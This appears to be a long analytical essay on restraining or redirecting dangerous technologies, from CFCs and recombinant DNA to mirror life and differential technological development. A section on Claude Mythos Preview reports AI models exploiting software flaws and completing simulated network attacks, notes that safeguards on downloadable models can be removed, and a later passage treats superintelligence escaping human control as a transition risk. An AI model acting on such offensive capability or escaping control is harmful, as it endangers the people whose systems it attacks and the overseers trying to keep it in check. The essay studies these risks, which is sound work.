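Large subsidies helped turn solar panels from a niche product into a mass-produced one. Engineers at Bell Labs in the United States made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but for decades solar power was too expensive for much beyond satellites and remote equipment. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. In 2000 Germany guaranteed anyone who installed panels about 50 euro cents for each kilowatt-hour they generated, several times the ordinary price of electricity, for twenty years. Chinese companies, with generous help from their own governments, built huge factories to supply Germany and the countries that copied its policy.

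Solar panels get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. Historically, the price has fallen by about 20% each time the world's total installed capacity has doubled. At that rate, a panel costs about 11% of its original price after ten doublings (0.8¹⁰). Heninger cites estimates that by 2020, electricity cost $29–42 per megawatt-hour from a large new American solar farm and $129–198 from a new nuclear reactor. The comparison slightly favours solar power because it leaves out the cost of supplying electricity after dark.

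German households paid for much of the early solar subsidy through a charge on their electricity, which helped lower the price of panels for everyone else. Some of the fall in price would probably have happened anyway, since solar manufacturers borrowed methods from the computer chip industry. But the low prices came from large-scale production, and without subsidies buyers would have had little reason to install enough expensive panels to support it.

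A country can subsidise a better technology without needing its rivals to hold back or even agree with it, which is a great advantage over restraint when countries are in a race. But subsidising a clean technology doesn't in itself remove the dirty one. The world burned a record amount of coal in 2024, long after solar power had become cheap, because demand for energy kept growing.

### Phasing out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

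The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift upwards and destroy ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

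Two years later governments agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence got stronger, they turned this into a full phase-out, which rich countries largely completed by 1996. Poorer countries had longer, and rich countries paid into a fund to help them switch. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and countries have stopped making about 99% of the chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world and in the 2060s over Antarctica.

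Only a few companies made CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. Once the big producers accepted that limits were coming, they had a reason to want the same rules for their competitors. They could also expect to sell the replacements.

Some of those replacements still had to be developed. DuPont had cut back its search for them around 1980, when strict rules began to look unlikely, and stepped it up again in 1986, when a treaty seemed close. The expectation of limits helped to produce the substitute that made them affordable, as the theory of directed technical change would predict.

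The treaty also barred members from trading CFCs with countries outside it, and extended the restrictions to products such as refrigerators. Staying out cost a country little while few others had joined, but once most had, it meant losing most of its customers and suppliers. These penalties helped make joining the better choice for any country that expected the others to join, as in an assurance game. The incentive to cooperate was unusually strong even without them. American officials had estimated that the benefit to the United States of preventing skin cancer would far exceed the cost of giving up CFCs, even if it acted alone.

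Some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They had detected the rise by sampling air thousands of kilometres away, without inspecting any factories. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Many of the first CFC substitutes also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those back too.

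Ten years after the Montreal Protocol, governments tried to limit greenhouse gases in a similar way with the Kyoto Protocol. They had far less success, and world emissions kept rising. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, many companies and countries sold them, and in 1997 nothing else could do the same job at a similar price. Redirection works best when a substitute gives people what they wanted from the old technology, and the ozone negotiators were close to having one.

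## Have scientists held back from research they could do?

The limits on weapons, reactors and CFCs came mostly from governments. Biologists have sometimes stopped their own research, although it was feasible and some of them badly wanted to do it. In other cases their funders stopped the work.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals. The biologist Robert Pollack worried that these genes might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he put off the next step, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

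Others moved faster, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. Scientists who heard about this asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and a small group of colleagues published an open letter asking researchers everywhere to stop some experiments until an international conference could assess them. TIME's *DOOMSDAY* describes the two main kinds as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but as far as anyone knows they all complied.

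The conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists attended, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. After four days, most of the scientists agreed that research should resume, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The full halt had lasted seven months.

In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers. For riskier work, researchers also had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The feared accidents didn't happen, and the NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978. By the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed special approval.

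Several things made it easy to comply. Few laboratories had the skills and materials for this work, and many of the people in them knew each other. The NIH paid for the vast majority of American projects and could withdraw its money. The letter's request was also small, since it covered only some experiments and came with a plan for ending the halt.

Compliance became harder once the research could make money. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the results and repeated the work within the rules. The guidelines did not legally bind private companies, though most said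 they would follow them.

Asilomar has become the standard example of scientists governing themselves, but it has many critics. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the halt and then to lift it. The organisers left biological warfare and the ethics of altering people off the agenda, and the Soviet Union was already expanding its secret germ-weapons programme. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the effort was a mistake because the danger was imaginary. Berg defended it, but wrote in 2008 that it would be hard to repeat in a field where many scientists work for companies. In the 1970s most had worked for public institutions and could speak freely.

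Watson's complaint is unfair to scientists who could not have known how the experiments would turn out. But because the risks proved small, they never had to decide whether to give up valuable research for decades. Asilomar is good evidence that a research community can stop for a few months to think, but very weak evidence about whether it would stop for longer.

### Editing the human germline

Germline editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that the resulting child can pass on to descendants. It became feasible after 2012, when researchers developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. In 2015 an international summit of scientists concluded that it would be irresponsible to try germline editing in a pregnancy until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed. The US Congress barred its drug regulator from considering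 applications to do so. By 2020 about 70 countries had prohibited the practice.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had simpler ways to prevent the father from infecting them. A third child from an edited embryo was born the next year. Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui had raised his own money and forged an ethics approval. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

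Most scientists condemned the experiment, and nobody has publicly claimed to have repeated it, so the norm survived. But it failed to prevent the first violation. Several American scientists had known or suspected what was going on and did not speak out publicly. The twins had already been born when the news broke, so the punishment could only discourage others from doing the same.

In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Meanwhile, start-ups were pursuing the technology. Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million, from backers including OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, to study whether embryo editing could be safe. Manhattan Genomics said it wanted to prevent inherited disease. Both said they would do careful research before attempting any pregnancy. But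 their investors are betting that the ban will eventually end, and a company can look for a country with looser laws.

The norm against embryo editing has so far held despite curiosity and ambition, but demand has been weak, so it has not been tested by a large market. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so very few would need editing. Many more people might pay for editing if it could reliably make children healthier or cleverer than their parents.

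### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The controversial kind makes a virus more dangerous or more infectious, in the hope of learning which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, revealed that they had altered a deadly bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year.

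In 2014, American government laboratories had a series of accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. That October, the White House paused federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to catch. It also asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about twenty projects, and the NIH later let roughly half of them continue, partly because some were helping to develop vaccines and treatments.

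The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a committee to review the riskiest proposals before funding them. The committee met in private and reviewed only a handful of projects. Critics thought the definition of risky work was so narrow that funders could avoid sending proposals to the committee. The dispute became far more bitter after the COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, because the NIH had helped pay for research on bat coronaviruses there. Scientists and politicians still disagree over whether that work counted as gain-of-function research.

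In May 2025, more than ten years after the first pause, President Trump ordered another pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy. They missed the 120-day deadline. The government had shown that it could stop a small number of projects quickly, but it still had not settled which experiments are too dangerous to do.

### What happened when America limited stem-cell funding

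Nobody has a good measure of how much the gain-of-function pause changed the course of research. Economists have studied a similar restriction on human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Scientists first isolated these cells in 1998, using a process that destroyed the embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cells that laboratories had already extracted, but he did not restrict privately funded work. He acted on moral objections rather than concerns about danger, but the effect on scientists should be similar to that of the gain-of-function pause.

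In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted later papers that cited the field's founding work and compared them with papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had helped to discover RNA interference at about the same time, and research on it faced no such limits. American stem-cell output was 35–40% lower than they would have expected without the limits. The shortfall was 59% in 2002 and 2003, but only 29% between 2004 and 2007. By 2007 they could no longer detect a difference between the United States and other countries.

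The fall began in 2001, too early for the August announcement to explain all of it. Scientists had been unsure since the 2000 election whether they would get any federal money, and some probably chose other projects. Furman and colleagues also found that the 25 leading American research universities recovered almost completely, while other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001.

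A later study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), concluded that the policy had no significant overall effect. It found that American scientists contributed to 34% of the world's papers on these cells between 1999 and 2010, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. The two results can be reconciled, because both studies found an early lag and then a recovery. Scientists published very few papers in the first five years, so a large fall in that period barely affects a total that runs to 2010.

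The restriction had more effect on where people did the research. States provided $250 million in 2007, and the work became concentrated in those that paid for it, especially California and Massachusetts. American scientists also worked more with colleagues in countries with permissive rules, writing papers with them 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive countries. In similar fields, the ratio was 1.5. Some researchers in China, India and Brazil saw American reluctance as their chance to catch up.

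Countries with stricter rules or strong cultural objections held back more. Ten of them, including Germany, France and Japan, contributed to 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but 25% of those on RNA interference. At 25%, they would have contributed to about 460 of the 1,847 stem cell papers instead of about 200. The gap suggests that a legal ban holds back research at home much more than a limit on one source of funding does, though neither stops the work elsewhere. Part of the gap may reflect scientists' own reluctance.

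The objections to using embryos also encouraged people to look for an alternative. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka, a Japanese scientist who wanted to avoid destroying embryos, turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells. Yamanaka's team and another did the same with human cells the next year. Many laboratories switched to the new method, which greatly eased the dispute. As with CFCs, a good substitute made restraint much easier.

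### Stopping mirror life before it exists

In these earlier cases, scientists could already do the work or were about to. The effort to prevent mirror life is a rare attempt to stop a technology at least a decade before anyone can build it. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life consistently uses one form of DNA and one form of protein. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

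In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against making mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against such bacteria. They could not rule out lethal infections across a large fraction of species, and thought that no countermeasure could reverse the spread. Some of the 38 had spent years working towards the technology, as two of them wrote in Think Global Health, and most had at first been sceptical of the danger. The warning is more credible because some of them were arguing against their own former goals.

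Adamala and colleagues proposed that funders refuse any project meant to create a mirror organism, that nobody make a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, and that governments consider monitoring sales of some ingredients. They opposed making even a weakened mirror bacterium, because someone could later remove the safeguards. Mirror-image molecules can't reproduce, and some might make longer-lasting medicines, so the group wanted to leave that research alone, along with most work on building ordinary cells from scratch.

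The evidence is still thin. Nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one, though scientists can safely test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules. In *Danger in the mirror*, Ireland (2026) reports that Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a British biosecurity expert, wants them to do that next. Other people worry about who is shaping the debate. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) notes that public agencies in the United States, China and Europe funded the early research, while much of the money behind the warnings comes from philanthropists concerned with existential risk. The source of the money is a reason to involve more people, but it isn't evidence that the warnings are wrong.

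The response has been quick by the standards of international politics, but mostly voluntary. Several American funders have said they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, and a UNESCO ethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and a Chinese arms control association jointly declared in February 2026 that mirror organisms should never exist. The British government has promised to work on the risks, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter on biological threats.

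However, no moratorium was in force in early 2026. This disappointed Fady, who thought a ban on deliberately creating mirror life should have been uncontroversial. Earlier steps are harder to agree on. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could help manufacture medicines but would also bring mirror life closer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, suggested starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises, and discussing limits on particular technologies later. It has since convened an international group to draft more detailed recommendations.

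Ireland (2026) reported in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that, as of July 2026, nobody was known to be trying to build a mirror organism. That is encouraging, but experts put the technology 10 to 30 years away, which means few people have yet had to give up anything they could make.

### Why these scientists could hold back

Few people could do most of this work, and many of them depended on the same few funders. Companies and armed forces also had little interest in the forbidden results. Those conditions made it fairly easy to agree on a halt, notice anyone who ignored it and make their career difficult. AI researchers who call for restraint often cite Asilomar, but the most advanced AI work happens inside companies that compete for customers and investors.

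Shared funders seem to matter less than weak demand. Stem-cell scientists wanted to continue, and many found new money within about three years. He Jiankui didn't need a public grant. Mirror life is easier to give up because chemists can make the useful molecules without it, so a mirror bacterium would add little commercial value. A government might still want one as a weapon, although an uncontrollable germ would threaten its own population too.

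Acting early also helps, because no company yet depends on the technology and no government fears losing it. But a field can open to more people over time. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, which would increase the number of people who might try.

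## Can protective technology be made to arrive first?

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria asked that no one ever build them. Such a request is unrealistic for a technology that many people already want. An alternative is to accept that a dangerous technology may arrive and prepare a defence first. Bostrom proposed this approach in 2002 as differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. For example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors developed faster, and germ weapons delayed as long as possible.

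### Changing the order

This approach can work even if Bostrom's completion conjecture is true and humanity will eventually obtain every important capability. In a passage quoted in the forum essay *Differential technological development*, Bostrom argued that steering research is not futile, because it also matters when a technology appears, who develops it and in what context, and funding can change all of these. He also noted that scientists often say cutting funding for a risky field is pointless because somebody else will do the work, but rarely say that increasing it is pointless, although the same reasoning applies.

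Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in year 10 and a defence against it in year 15, leaving people unprotected for five years. Delaying the dangerous technology by three years, to year 13, cuts the gap to two years. Bringing the defence forward by three years, to year 12, does the same. Doing both removes the gap, because the defence then arrives a year before the danger. This takes only three years of delay, whereas delay alone would take five.

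Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors, including Sandberg and Dafoe, set out a fuller version of the idea in 2022. They distinguished technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it:

- Safety technology makes the risky technology itself less dangerous, as a containment building does for a nuclear reactor.
- Defensive technology protects people without changing the risky technology, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus.
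- Substitute technology provides similar benefits at less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal plants.

Safety technologies, substitutes and defences need cooperation from different people. A safety technology is useless if the people who run the dangerous machine won't install it, and a substitute has to be good enough for customers to switch. A defence can work against somebody who refuses to cooperate, which makes it especially valuable against terrorists and hostile states.

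### When the gap stays the same

Sometimes nobody can build the defence until the danger exists. If the defence then takes five years to build, delaying the danger from year 10 to year 13 also delays the defence from year 15 to year 18, and people are still unprotected for five years. AI companies make a similar argument when they say they must build more capable models to learn how to align them. The physicist Michael Nielsen agrees in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that this research needs such models, but he warns that the approach will also lead to much more capable systems that nobody has aligned.

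A single discovery can also advance both the danger and the defence. If a breakthrough in genetics brings both forward by three years, the five unprotected years just begin three years sooner. The mathematician John von Neumann thought that most research was like this. In a 1955 essay quoted in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), he argued that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs", because helpful and dangerous methods are too closely entangled. He expected any separation to break down within about a decade. Clancy replies that even a few years could be valuable if transformative AI might arrive soon.

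Attackers may also adopt new technology faster than defenders do. Suppose the danger arrives in year 13 and the defence in year 12, but hospitals, companies and governments take six years to put the defence into use. They are not protected until year 18, so the gap is five years again. An attacker can start using a new tool the day it works, and may need to find only one unprotected target.

### Speeding up defence without slowing anything down

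Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in a 2023 essay, *My Techno-Optimism*. He wanted people to put much more effort into technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as secure software, cleaner indoor air and early detection of epidemics. He was wary of slowing technology down, partly because an authority strong enough to stop everyone else could become dangerous. Defensive acceleration, like a subsidy for clean energy, doesn't require rivals to agree.

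But in the example above, someone who refuses to delay the danger has to bring the defence forward by the full five years. Buterin later accepted that this might not be possible for superintelligence. In January 2025 he discussed an emergency measure that could cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two, to give people more time to prepare.

Somebody also has to pay for the defences. Nielsen observes that markets provide safety well when customers can see the danger and bear it themselves. After several crashes of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to measure or falls on other people. Few customers will pay to protect strangers from an epidemic that may never happen, so much defensive work will need money from governments or charities.

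Nielsen also thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans on profitable technologies just because some people would break them. He answers that locks on a house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He adds that whether a technology is profitable depends partly on public opinion, as opposition to nuclear power showed.

He also points to ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. The United States pressed it to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen thinks a competitor might need well over a decade to catch up. A restriction that eventually fails can still be useful if it lasts until the defence is ready. Bostrom himself accepted imperfect rules for ozone-destroying chemicals, and his objection is much stronger for self-replicating machines.

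### Giving defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company withheld the model from general release. As Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that look after important software. These organisations were to find and fix the flaws in their systems before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

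The same model could help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic therefore could not develop the defence before the danger existed, but it could let defenders use the model first.

Outside researchers largely confirmed that the model was a large advance, at least for attackers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, assessed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It estimated that the model's ability to exploit known flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), but was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations were spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily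 checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Fixing flaws soon became harder than finding them. Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 of these to the maintainers of open-source software, many of whom are volunteers. The maintainers had fixed 75, or 14%, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. The company expected many more fixes soon, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Organisations with paid staff could move faster. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw.

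The head start was short. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) noted that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. Epoch AI explains that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and others used tests too easy to separate the two models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5, and also completed a second simulated attack that no earlier model had managed.

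That lead lasted only until the summer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July and updated in August with an American government testing centre, reported that four publicly released models had completed the simulated attack on a company network, the best of them in seven out of ten attempts. The partners' advantage over people using public models had therefore lasted between three weeks and about four months, depending on the test.

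Models that anybody can download take longer to catch up, but they may be more dangerous once they do, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of them 4 to 7 months behind the leading models, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar estimate. If the 4-to-7-month gap holds, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026, though AISI warns that its figures don't predict how quickly such models will match the largest recent advances. Kimi K3, a Chinese model due to be released for download in late July, completed the attack on the company network once in ten attempts. It was still much worse than the best models at exploiting flaws. In 41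 tests on a browser component, it never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so in about 20.

In October, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". One was PHP2Shell, a flaw in a programming language that many websites use. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes overstretched security teams but takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now trying to fix the internet. Meanwhile, AI models kept improving. On 2 December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built.

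Later models can't exploit the flaws that the partners fixed, so even a head start of a few weeks was worth having. But it was too short for volunteers to deal with thousands of reports, or for everyone else to install the fixes. Nobody can say how many attacks it prevented, because nobody knows what attackers would have done if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. Anthropic had also created the danger its partners were preparing for, although Epoch's trend suggests that other companies would have reached the same level by about November anyway.

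### Who decides what counts as protective?

Anthropic chose who got early access to Mythos Preview. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Ten days later the American government ordered it to stop all foreigners from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and to comply Anthropic had to cut off every customer's access to them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Organisations outside the United States that want to use American models for defence therefore depend on decisions by a company and a government that don't answer to them.

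Deciding whether a technology is protective can be even harder. A country with a shield against nuclear missiles may be more willing to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation. A country planning a biological attack could vaccinate its own people beforehand. Nielsen has heard some well-informed people call brain–computer interfaces obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive.

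Opinions about which technologies are protective also change. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth hastening. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could help defend against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Nielsen suspects that few people would now class work on superintelligence as protective, and points out that it would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. CFCs were introduced as a safer substitute for the toxic ammonia in refrigerators, and chemists took more than 40 years to discover that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer.

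Forecasters often fail to predict even which technologies will arrive. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had experts check the list in 2002. They judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, although about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right. Predicting how people will use an invention is probably harder, since it also depends on what else exists by then and who can afford it.

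Experts disagree about the size of the dangers too. Clancy examined a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a good record on short-term predictions, estimated long-term risks. One was the chance that, by 2050, an engineered germ would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. Even after the groups had seen each other's arguments, the specialists' median estimate was 8% and the superforecasters' was 1.5%. Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecasts of the annual risk of human extinction were 140 times as high as the superforecasters'.

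People can do some protective work without settling these disagreements. Fixing a software flaw or detecting an epidemic sooner is useful on almost any forecast, whereas delaying a technology that could also save lives needs much better evidence. Nielsen recommends that independent groups with different points of view regularly reassess whether a line of work is protective. Funders would then have to be willing to stop paying for a project they once considered safe.

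## Does delay reduce the total risk or only postpone it?

Delaying a dangerous technology gives people time to prepare for it, but they still face other risks while they wait. State risks accumulate for as long as a society stays in a dangerous condition. For example, a nuclear war could start in any year, so the total chance of one grows the longer the world keeps its arsenals. A transition risk arises only once, when a society adopts a new technology. If the first superintelligent AI might escape human control, most of that danger comes when people create it, so the risk doesn't recur with each year of delay.

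Delay therefore adds to state risk, and it reduces transition risk only if people use the time to prepare. McAleese (2022) compared the two effects in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, using rough guesses. One was that superintelligence would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it had arrived in 2022, and another was that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers carry an existential risk of only about 0.0001% a year. If they were the only other threat, a year's delay would remove about 10,000 times as much risk as it added. Engineered germs and nuclear weapons are much more dangerous, and an aligned superintelligence might protect people from them. On McAleese's guesses, delay stops reducing the total risk once these other risks together exceed about 1%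 a year.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a society faces an annual background risk *r* of catastrophe until it successfully adopts a new technology, which ends that risk. Adopting the technology today would cause a catastrophe with probability *p*, but preparation lowers that probability at a rate *k* per year. If the society waits *T* years, its chance of surviving both the wait and the transition is e^(−*rT*) × (1 − *p*·e^(−*kT*)).

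The best delay is *T* = (1/*k*) × ln(*p*(*k* + *r*)/*r*), as long as that is positive. At that point, preparing slightly longer would reduce the total risk by as much as the added background risk would raise it. If the formula gives zero or less, the society should go ahead at once.

With *p* at 20%, going ahead immediately gives an 80% chance of survival. The table shows how much the best delay raises that chance.

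| Background risk per year (*r*) | Rate at which preparation lowers the transition risk (*k*) | Best delay | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 9 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 30 years | 96% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 79 years | 84% |
| 1% | 10% | 8 years | 84% |
| 1% | 1% | None | 80% |
| Any | 0% | None | 80% |

If preparation achieves nothing, delay never helps. Some delay is worthwhile only if *k*, the proportional rate at which preparation lowers the transition risk, is greater than *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*, where *r* is the annual background risk and *p* is the transition risk without delay. If the transition risk is 20%, preparation must reduce it by more than 0.4% of its value each year when the background risk is 0.1% a year, and by more than 4% when the background risk is 1%.

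In the second row, most of the benefit comes early. Waiting ten years raises the chance of survival to 92%, and waiting 60 years instead of 30 lowers it only from 96% to 94%. Misjudging the delay does more harm when the background risk is 1%. Waiting 30 years would then reduce the chance of survival to 73%, which is worse than not waiting.

In practice, preparation is unlikely to progress at the same rate for decades. If research halved the transition risk in two years and then stalled, the society should wait only two years. The background risk could also rise during the wait. A pause on new AI models would leave existing ones in use, and if those made it easier to create biological weapons, the best delay would be shorter.

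### Could faster growth be safer?

Some economists think that slowing technology down usually makes a catastrophe more likely in the long run. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from the idea that some stages of development are more dangerous than others. Suppose a civilisation has to pass through a stage with a 0.2% annual risk of catastrophe. The total risk is about 10% if this takes 50 years, but about 5% if the civilisation develops twice as fast and takes 25. Stopping partway through the stage would be the worst choice, because the total risk would reach about 86% over a thousand years.

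Growth may also make people more careful. As people get richer, they value an extra dollar of spending less and staying alive more, so they become willing to give up more income for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that annual risk can then rise for a while and later fall towards zero. They call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after similar curves in economics. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

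Their own simulation sets today's annual risk at 0.1% and the chance of long-term survival at about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

The argument also applies only to speeding up all technology together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast dangerous technology advances, so accelerating that technology can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. Many people who want to slow AI think the world is in roughly this position, because laws, treaties and some kinds of safety research take years regardless of how quickly models improve. Slowing frontier AI would also leave vaccines, clean energy and most other technologies free to advance.

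Transition risk further weakens the case for speed. Developing technologies sooner doesn't change the total risk if each carries a fixed risk whenever it arrives, but it can increase the total if haste makes each step more dangerous. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". But according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth does increase transition risk if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

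Much depends on whether governments would spend their new wealth on safety. According to a forum *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model treated consumption as the source of the danger, when the worst risks probably come from technology. The 2024 version makes technology the source, which largely answers that objection, but it still assumes that policy responds well. Rich countries that fear each other may keep racing anyway. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if people lock in the values of a transformative AI before they recognise the danger, they may never adopt the safety measures.

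A reader commenting on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* objects that if risk is low today but a very dangerous period lies ahead, stopping before it might be better than hurrying through. Trammell and Aschenbrenner can fairly reply that stopping forever would leave today's risk in place forever. That is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but a temporary stop could make the dangerous period safer if people used the time to prepare.

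### How much risk are the benefits worth?

Even if delay reduces the risk of catastrophe, people may prefer to have the benefits sooner. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. In his first model, every year of using the AI carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He made up that figure to show how the trade-off works.

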